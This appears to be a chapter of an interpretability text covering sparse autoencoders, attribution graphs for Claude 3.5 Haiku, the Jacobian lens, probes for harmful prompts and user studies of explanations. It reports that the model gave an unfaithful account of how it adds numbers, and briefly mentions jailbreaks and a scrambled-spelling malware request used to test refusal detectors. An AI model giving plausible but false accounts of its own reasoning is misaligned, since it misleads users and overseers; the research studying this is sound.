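Looking at what each unit responds to is the simplest way to find concepts, but it often fails because one unit tends to respond to several unrelated things (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). A likely reason is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than units and spreads each concept over several units. The following example is an invented layer with two units and three concepts.

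| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 0 | 1 |
| Chess | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Unit 1 is active for both Texas and chess, so it has no single meaning. The arrangement works as long as few texts involve more than one of the concepts. But an analyst who sees the activity (0.6, 0.8) can't tell whether the text is about chess or a mixture of Texas (0.6) and music (0.8).

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It turns the layer's activity *x* into a long list of strengths *a*ᵢ, one per internal feature, and rebuilds the activity by adding up the internal features' directions *d*ᵢ, so that *x̂* = Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. In its basic form, training minimises

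‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity term, which penalises active internal features and so keeps most strengths at zero. In the example, both interpretations can rebuild (0.6, 0.8) exactly, but chess alone has a penalty of λ while the mixture has a penalty of 1.4λ, so the autoencoder represents the input as chess alone. If λ is 0.1, the best strength for chess is 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error it introduces. The sparsity term causes some reconstruction error even when the right direction is available.

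Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, because they label each internal feature afterwards, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most. However, the preference for short explanations is only an assumption, and it can produce the wrong answer, such as "chess" for a text about music in Texas.

### From Dallas to Austin

An autoencoder shows which internal features are active but not how one leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues developed a method for tracing these connections. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024.

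The model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from the activity that enters them. The transcoder has 30 million features. Each feature takes its input from the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers produces a replacement model that is easier to interpret than the original.

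The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They copy the original model's attention patterns and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

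With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one internal feature on another is a simple product:

effect = activity of the source × weight from source to target

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Texas" has an activity of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.3, so its effect is 0.6. If another internal feature adds 0.5 and an error node adds 0.1, the total input to "say Austin" is 1.2, and half of it comes from "Texas". The method builds on older ones by applying feature attribution to one internal step at a time.

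An attribution graph shows all these effects, from the words of the prompt to the output. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so software removes the weakest nodes. The reduced graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining internal features and group similar ones by hand.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin". A direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" suggests that the model uses a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

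Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing the activity of the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

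For the last test, the researchers took the "California" activity from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The result is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. It is weaker evidence of how much that step normally contributes, because the researchers often made changes much larger than any that occur naturally. In another experiment, for example, they needed six times the usual activity to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. They also typically tried the change at several layers and used the one where it had the largest effect.

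The graphs sometimes revealed steps that the researchers had not expected. When they asked the model to continue a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began that line, though the researchers had assumed it would choose the rhyme when it reached the end. When they activated a different planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the words.

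### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph shows that it reaches this answer along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and leads to "ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

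When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same internal features as before, so the model had not switched methods.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its parameters until it added correctly, while it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Its explanation of how it adds is therefore plausible but unfaithful.

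Changing the internal features largely confirmed the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the estimated size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91 instead, so the description of the paths is useful but incomplete.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

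### What the graphs leave out

These examples are among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for a smaller test model with 18 layers. Even for the smaller model, the uncorrected replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. That test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

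The error nodes make up the difference on a single prompt, but the graph does not show where their activity comes from. In one case, a request for malicious software was written with scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the reason for the refusal.

Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph showed that the model answered "B" because an internal feature had marked B as the correct option. It didn't show the interesting part, which was how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

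Rudin's objection to stand-in models also applies, because the replacement model may not take the same steps as the original. The cross-layer design in particular could hide steps that the model takes. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a simpler transcoder showed a chain of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into internal features in the first layer, which made the graph shorter and easier to read.

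Unlike Rudin's stand-ins, the graph makes predictions that researchers can test inside the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer, so a single connection in a graph is more reliable than a long chain of them.

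The internal features also depend on how researchers train the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders divided the word's uses more finely. The random start of training could matter too, because the loss rewards any accurate reconstruction that uses few features. Grouping similar features by hand reduces the problem, but the groups depend on the researchers' judgment. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, may help by learning general and specific concepts together.

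### Comparisons with simpler probes

An imperfect set of internal features could still be useful. One way to test this is to compare it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to detect one chosen property from a model's activity. TCAV trains the same kind of classifier to find a concept's direction.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up spurious features.

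| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the layer's activity | Nearly perfect, including on the new prompts |
| One internal feature | Failed to fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 internal features | Good on prompts like the training ones, clearly worse on the new ones |

Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

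Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. The researchers recall in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that early results looked promising until they compared them with stronger alternatives. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

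Smith and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from one failure. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, in which case an autoencoder could work properly without having an internal feature for it. Autoencoders also helped the team find spurious features in its data. For example, harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Correcting these differences may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have relied on them. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect such problems.

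A more basic reply is that probes serve a different purpose. A probe needs labelled examples of a property someone has already chosen, and it may detect information that the model contains but doesn't use. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a probe may be enough to test an idea about how a model works, but argue that finding the right idea is often harder. For example, nobody would have trained a probe for "6 plus 9" to explain the date of a journal article. The 2025 comparisons are therefore strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect known properties, but weaker evidence against using them to explore. Smith and colleagues still recommend them for investigating puzzling behaviour.

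### Words the model is ready to use

A newer method needs neither a transcoder nor a replacement model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity at a layer into a ranked list of words. It starts with the kind of gradient used in a saliency map, but measures how the model's final layer responds to a small change in an earlier layer. It then averages these gradients over 1,000 texts:

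*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(earlier layer)

Here *h* is the activity at one position in the text, and the average includes effects on that position and later ones. Multiplying an activity by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The average matters because the same activity has different effects in different texts. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", activity that represents a spider leads to the answer "8", but over many texts it more often leads the model to write "spider". The lens therefore shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model answered "6".

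They repeated this test on 50 prompts that, like the Dallas prompt, need an unstated intermediate fact. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate fact before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap works only because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

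The J-space, the researchers' name for the part of the activity that the lens can express in a few words, accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. Yet it has a large effect on this kind of reasoning. In another test with 90 prompts, the researchers split the model's representation of each intermediate fact into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading back into the J-space.

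Other computations don't depend on the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage and asked to name a famous author in that language, and it named García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage with the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown the word "Spanish" in both tasks, so a word's presence doesn't prove that the model is using it.

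The lens can also only show concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. An internal feature such as "the sum is near 92" has no such name, so the lens would probably miss part of the addition circuit. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. An attribution graph can show such connections, and Gurnee and colleagues regard the methods as complementary. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, especially in the first third of the network.

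The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They discussed the work with the researchers before publication, and their questions contributed to changes in the paper. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings neither establish nor rule out subjective experience.

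### Who can read them

At present, mainly specialists read attribution graphs, which often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but checking it by experiment can take longer. Experts also make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", and noticed the error only because they could test it on every pair of two-digit numbers. They could not run such a complete check on a feature for harmful requests, for example.

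Tracing a new prompt also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't do it with Claude, but they can study open models. Lin (2025), in *The Residual Stream*, reports that the website Neuronpedia lets users create attribution graphs for models such as Qwen3 4B and change the models' internal features. Neuronpedia also offers Jacobian lens results for open models. The lens's lists of words are much easier to read than a graph, but as the Spanish passage shows, an experiment is needed to find out which of the words affected the answer.

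## What non-experts learn from explanations of a model

Attribution graphs can take specialists hours to understand, and many people who use a model's predictions have no technical training. A short formula or a highlighted passage should suit them better. In experiments, such explanations have sometimes helped people predict a model's output. There is less evidence that they help people notice when the output is wrong.

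### Four versions of the same price model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model helps the people who use it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

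In the first experiment, 1,250 participants were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment except one, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

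After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. They first guessed what the model would predict, which is a forward simulation test. They then saw the actual prediction and estimated the price themselves.

The researchers expected the model with two visible weights to be the easiest to predict, and they expected people to follow it more closely than the model with eight hidden weights. Following it would have been sensible, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. They also expected the groups to differ in how well they corrected the model's large mistakes, but they registered no direction for this difference, because someone who understands a model might find its errors more easily or trust it too much.

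Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
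| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

Two visible weights made the model easier to predict, but people did not follow this version significantly more closely than the one with eight hidden weights, and their price estimates were no better. Having a model helped a great deal, however it was presented. The group that saw eight visible weights did worst of the four on all three measures, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

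### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would correct a large mistake by the model. They invented one of these, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted a price of $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would have with one bathroom.

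Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that participants who saw the two weights estimated $1.48 million on average, so they hardly corrected the model's prediction. Overall, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than people who didn't. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants with visible weights made larger errors on its price than those with hidden weights, and those with no model made the smallest errors.

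A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole, gave much the same results. The third experiment changed the procedure. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

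Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Again, people did not give significantly more weight to the model with two visible weights than to the one with eight hidden weights. But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

The researchers had two possible explanations. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price, so people who could predict the model well had a number on the screen that was too high, which may have influenced their estimates. Alternatively, the weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

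In the fourth experiment, the researchers left out the guess and warned half of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again led people to correct the model less, but among those who were warned there was no significant difference. The guess therefore can't fully explain this effect. The researchers suggest information overload, which fits the effect of the warning, but they did not measure attention directly, and the model had only two features.

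Visible weights did help the researchers. They saw that the weight on bathrooms was large and designed an apartment that would exploit it, much as doctors found the asthma error by reading the pneumonia model. In both cases, experts were inspecting a model to find where it would fail, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another and nothing prompted them to look for faults.

### Highlights in the wrong place

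The weights in the apartment experiments were completely faithful to the model, but post hoc explanations often aren't. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithful an explanation must be for people to predict a model's output.

The study's 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Either about a third or about two thirds reported a technical background; the columns in the paper's summary give conflicting figures.

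The counts for the separate groups add up to 66 people, so a third is probably correct. Each participant saw graphs of a line that wandered at random across 200 points. At a random position, the researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points long. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a highlight to know which one determined the class.

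The researchers set the classes themselves instead of using a real AI model, so they knew exactly what a faithful explanation would highlight. They then shifted the highlight sideways so that it overlapped the added peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

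| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at full overlap. The comparison between 85% and full overlap was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with both no drop and a drop of more than 10 percentage points. The researchers could rule out a drop that large between 70% and 55%.

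Baer and colleagues interpret this pattern as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% overlap, but a steady decline that ends when people are guessing would also fit these results. Accuracy at 70% overlap was already close to guessing, so it could hardly fall further. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points.

Even a highlight with full overlap helped only some participants. Of the 51, 23 predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. The highlight showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out that the difference between a peak and a valley was what mattered. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

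Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe the difference. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap.

Every group in the experiment saw highlights. The results therefore can't show whether the misplaced ones misled people or just failed to help them.

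### What a forward simulation test can measure

Forward simulation gives researchers an objective score, because each prediction either matches the model's output or doesn't. It also separates understanding from trust, since participants don't see an output they could accept without understanding it. Baer and colleagues regard it as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict a model in a simple task is unlikely to help them make decisions with a more complex one.

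But people can score high without knowing the model's rule. Nine high scorers described it wrongly. A high score also doesn't mean that someone will notice a bad prediction. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model hardly corrected its mistake about the three bathrooms. Baer and colleagues could not test whether people notice mistakes, because their simulated AI was always right.

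An explanation can also reveal the model output that participants are asked to predict. LIME's explanations, for example, include an estimate of that output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They also used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so that participants couldn't succeed by working out the correct answer instead of predicting the model's.

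The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. Next, they saw the same 16 examples with explanations and took the test again. In a second kind of test, counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its output and explanation, and predicted the model's output for a changed version of that input.

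Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11 percentage points on the census records but by only one point on the reviews. One likely reason is that every census record has the same features, so a weight learned from one person helps with the next, while a word's weight helps only with reviews that contain that word.

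The only other significant gain was 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, from a method that shows which stored example an input most resembles. Two of the 20 overlapping comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one if no explanation helped. Participants had also seen the examples once before the explanations, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

Asking people how good an explanation is doesn't solve these problems. Hase and Bansal found that participants' ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) studied 200 people who used a system that classifies texts as positive or negative. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt, but not how often people predicted its output correctly. Making the system more random led people to make more mistakes, but did not change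 how predictable it felt.

### Accepting wrong advice

In many decisions, people see a model's output and choose whether to accept it. Accepting it when it is wrong is called overreliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied overreliance with 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

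People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing just the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

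A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how this happens. Some participants saw highlights only for the class the AI had chosen. If a review began with praise and ended with criticism, highlighting the praise could lead them to overlook the ending. Other participants also saw highlights for the opposite class, in a different colour. This made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but they did slightly worse overall. In the main study, the researchers tried showing the second set of highlights only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

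Baer and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance and improve decisions. Schuff and colleagues describe a study of stock price predictions in which explanations helped people estimate whether the AI's outputs were correct.

Interface features called cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept advice and can reduce overreliance, according to work cited in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026). Asking people for their own estimate first, as in the third apartment experiment, may work similarly. However, people may not like such features. Schuff and colleagues report a trade-off between how highly people rate a system and how well they perform with it.

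### Asking a chatbot about the model

Users can't ask a fixed explanation follow-up questions, so researchers have begun to add chatbots that can answer them. According to Kruschel and colleagues, earlier studies found that people answered questions about a model faster with a conversational system than with a fixed display, and understood the model better. But a fluent chatbot could also make people think they understand more than they do.

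Kruschel and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 42 people, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals with help from an additive model similar to the pneumonia model. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All participants saw the model's curves. One group could also question a chatbot based on a large language model, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Neither group could use this help during the final test.

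| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model fails | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. The researchers expect a larger study to find much the same, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either kind of help. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had, and may already have learned most of what they needed from the curves. The pilot had no group without help, so it can't show whether either kind was useful.

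Both groups predicted bicycle rentals better than the model did, whereas people in the apartment experiments did worse than their model on ordinary apartments. The difference probably comes more from the bicycle model's flaws than from the explanations. The researchers had told participants that the model was imperfect, and half of the practice examples were cases it predicted badly.

### Why the results conflict

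Part of the disagreement comes from how accurate the AI is compared with the people it advises. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, people's accuracy changes by

10 × *a* − 10 × (1 − *a*) = 10 × (2*a* − 1) percentage points

Accuracy rises by 7.4 points when the AI is right 87% of the time and by 2 points when it is right 60% of the time, but doesn't change when it is right 50% of the time. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without helping anyone tell good advice from bad.

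Bansal and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting benefits had mostly used AI systems that were much more accurate than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75% and the AI alone 87%, so the participants would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. The same was true of the ordinary apartments, where the model's average error was about $200,000, lower than that of any group of participants.

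People also need some knowledge of their own to reject a bad prediction. Anyone who has cycled in a strong wind can see that the bicycle model is wrong about wind. Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment had no such knowledge, because the researchers had designed the graphs to exclude it. Baer and colleagues also cite a study of bird identification in which incorrect explanations did more harm to non-experts than to experts. Results from one group of users may therefore not apply to another, even with the same explanation.

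Incentives may matter too. The apartment experiments paid everyone a fixed amount, so participants earned nothing extra for studying the weights or checking the number of bathrooms. The bicycle study paid a bonus of up to £8 for accurate predictions. Neither study varied the payment between groups, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The conclusion also depends on which outcome the researchers measure. Seeing two weights helped people predict the apartment model's output, made no clear difference to how closely they followed it, and made them worse at correcting its largest mistakes. In the experiment with Dutch house prices, interval counterfactuals reduced people's errors but did not improve forward simulation. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten experts to use SHAP and two other explanation methods. The novices rated the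 explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, but the study did not test whether they could predict the model's output or find its errors.

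## A firefighting agent that explains itself by its goals

The methods described so far explain a single output or a whole model, but people who work alongside a robot or a virtual character usually want to know why it acted as it did. Around 2010, a Dutch research group developed virtual firefighters for use in training. These agents explain an action by stating the goal or belief behind it.

In this kind of training, a trainee commands a team of virtual characters. If a character ignores an order, the trainee can't tell whether it misunderstood or had a reason to disobey, so he doesn't know whether to speak more clearly or give better orders. An instructor could explain, but Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010) that experts are often scarce, which is one reason to use virtual characters. The researchers therefore wanted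 the characters to explain themselves.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The firefighter is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that chooses its actions using three kinds of stored data. Beliefs are statements the program treats as true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently carrying out a plan for. The names come from the way people talk about each other.

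*Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* gives the example of a delivery drone, simplified here.

| Kind of data | Contents |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Package 1 goes to a townhouse 20 minutes away, which has no charger |
| | Package 2 goes to a school 20 minutes away, which has a charger |
| | The battery will last 22 minutes |
| Desires | Deliver package 1; deliver package 2 |
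| Intention | Deliver package 2 |
| Plan | Fly to the school |

The drone would reach either address with two minutes of battery left, and it could recharge only at the school. An operator who asks why it is delivering package 2 first can find a likely reason among its beliefs.

The firefighter's goals form a tree with its main goal at the top. Each goal divides into smaller goals or plans until only actions remain. The conditions in brackets are beliefs that the agent must have before it takes a branch.

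- Handle the incident
  - Save the victim (if there is a victim)
    - Go to the house
    - Carry the victim away
  - Extinguish the fire (if there is a fire)
    - Use water (if water is available)
      - Go to the house
      - Put water on the fire
    - Use foam (if there is no water)

Saving a victim takes priority over extinguishing a fire. If the agent sees a victim while fighting the fire, it interrupts its work and carries the victim away.

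### Finding the answer in the tree

Suppose the agent has gone into the house to rescue someone, and the trainee asks why. The program starts at that action and moves up the tree. The parent goal, which is directly above the action, gives the answer "To save the victim." The enabling belief, which made the agent adopt that goal, gives the answer "Because there is a victim."

Going to the house is also the first step in using water, so the trainee might still think that the agent went there to fight the fire. To rule this out, the program can follow both branches up to the point where they meet and report why the agent chose one over the other. The explanation is then that there is a victim and saving a victim takes priority.

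The complete list of reasons for an action is usually too long. If the agent uses foam, the full explanation is that it wants to handle the incident, there is a fire, it therefore wants to extinguish the fire, and there is no water. The trainee already knows about the incident and can see the fire, so the program can answer only "There is no water."

Debrief, a program from 1994, explained the decisions of artificial fighter pilots by repeatedly changing the remembered situation and observing how the decision changed, much as LIME does with a photograph. Harbers and colleagues note that it could work out what a pilot's beliefs must have been but had no access to the actual beliefs. This matters when the same action can have different reasons. A firefighter may search a basement on his own initiative or because his commander told him to, and his behaviour looks the same in both cases.

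### How such an answer can still be wrong

The agent's answer should be faithful because it comes from the same goals and beliefs that produce the action, but it can still go wrong in several ways.

An agent can't explain a priority it acts on if that priority isn't stored as data. Suppose the agent should extinguish a fire before saving a victim if there is a danger of explosion, because an explosion could injure many more people. A programmer can write the explosion rule first, then the rule for saving a victim, then the rule for an ordinary fire, and have the agent use the first rule whose condition holds. The agent can then report its belief that there is a danger of explosion. But it can't report that preventing an explosion takes priority over saving a victim, because only the order of the rules expresses that. For the agent to explain the priority, the programmer has to record it separately.

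The agent also needs a record of what it did and why. An interruption can leave a finished action out of the record if the agent records actions afterwards, or leave an unfinished action in it if the agent records them beforehand. The programmer can avoid both errors by making the action and its record a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Sometimes a true answer is misleading. If the agent set out to fight the fire and saw the victim only when it arrived, "To extinguish the fire" correctly explains why it went to the house. But a trainee who hears this may conclude that the agent still hasn't noticed the victim.

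The answer also depends on how the designers arranged the tree. For example, going to the head officer can be a separate step before reporting new information, or it can be part of reporting it. The agent does the same thing in both cases, but the action has a different parent goal, so the agent may give a different answer. Harbers and colleagues therefore advise designers to pay attention to the tree's structure even where it doesn't affect behaviour.

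### Which answers people preferred

Harbers and colleagues describe three small studies of what explanations people want. In the first, eight instructors from the Dutch navy played a 20-minute scenario about a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained a single goal or belief and 26 contained two. The researchers were able to classify all 114 parts as goals (62) or beliefs (52), though they don't claim this is the only way to classify them.

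The instructors then chose the most useful of four ready-made answers for each action. In the second study, 20 people with no firefighting experience did the same for 16 actions by a leading firefighter at a house fire. The preferred answer depended partly on the action's place in the tree.

| Type of action | Who chose | Parent goal | Goal above that | Nearest belief | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
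| Step in a fixed order | Instructors | 51% | 21% | 28% | 0% |
| | Novices | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| Required step, order not fixed | Instructors | 33% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| | Novices | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| One of several alternatives | Novices | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| Step needed only in some situations | Novices | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

The "other answer" was a belief higher up the tree for the instructors and the next goal or action for the novices.

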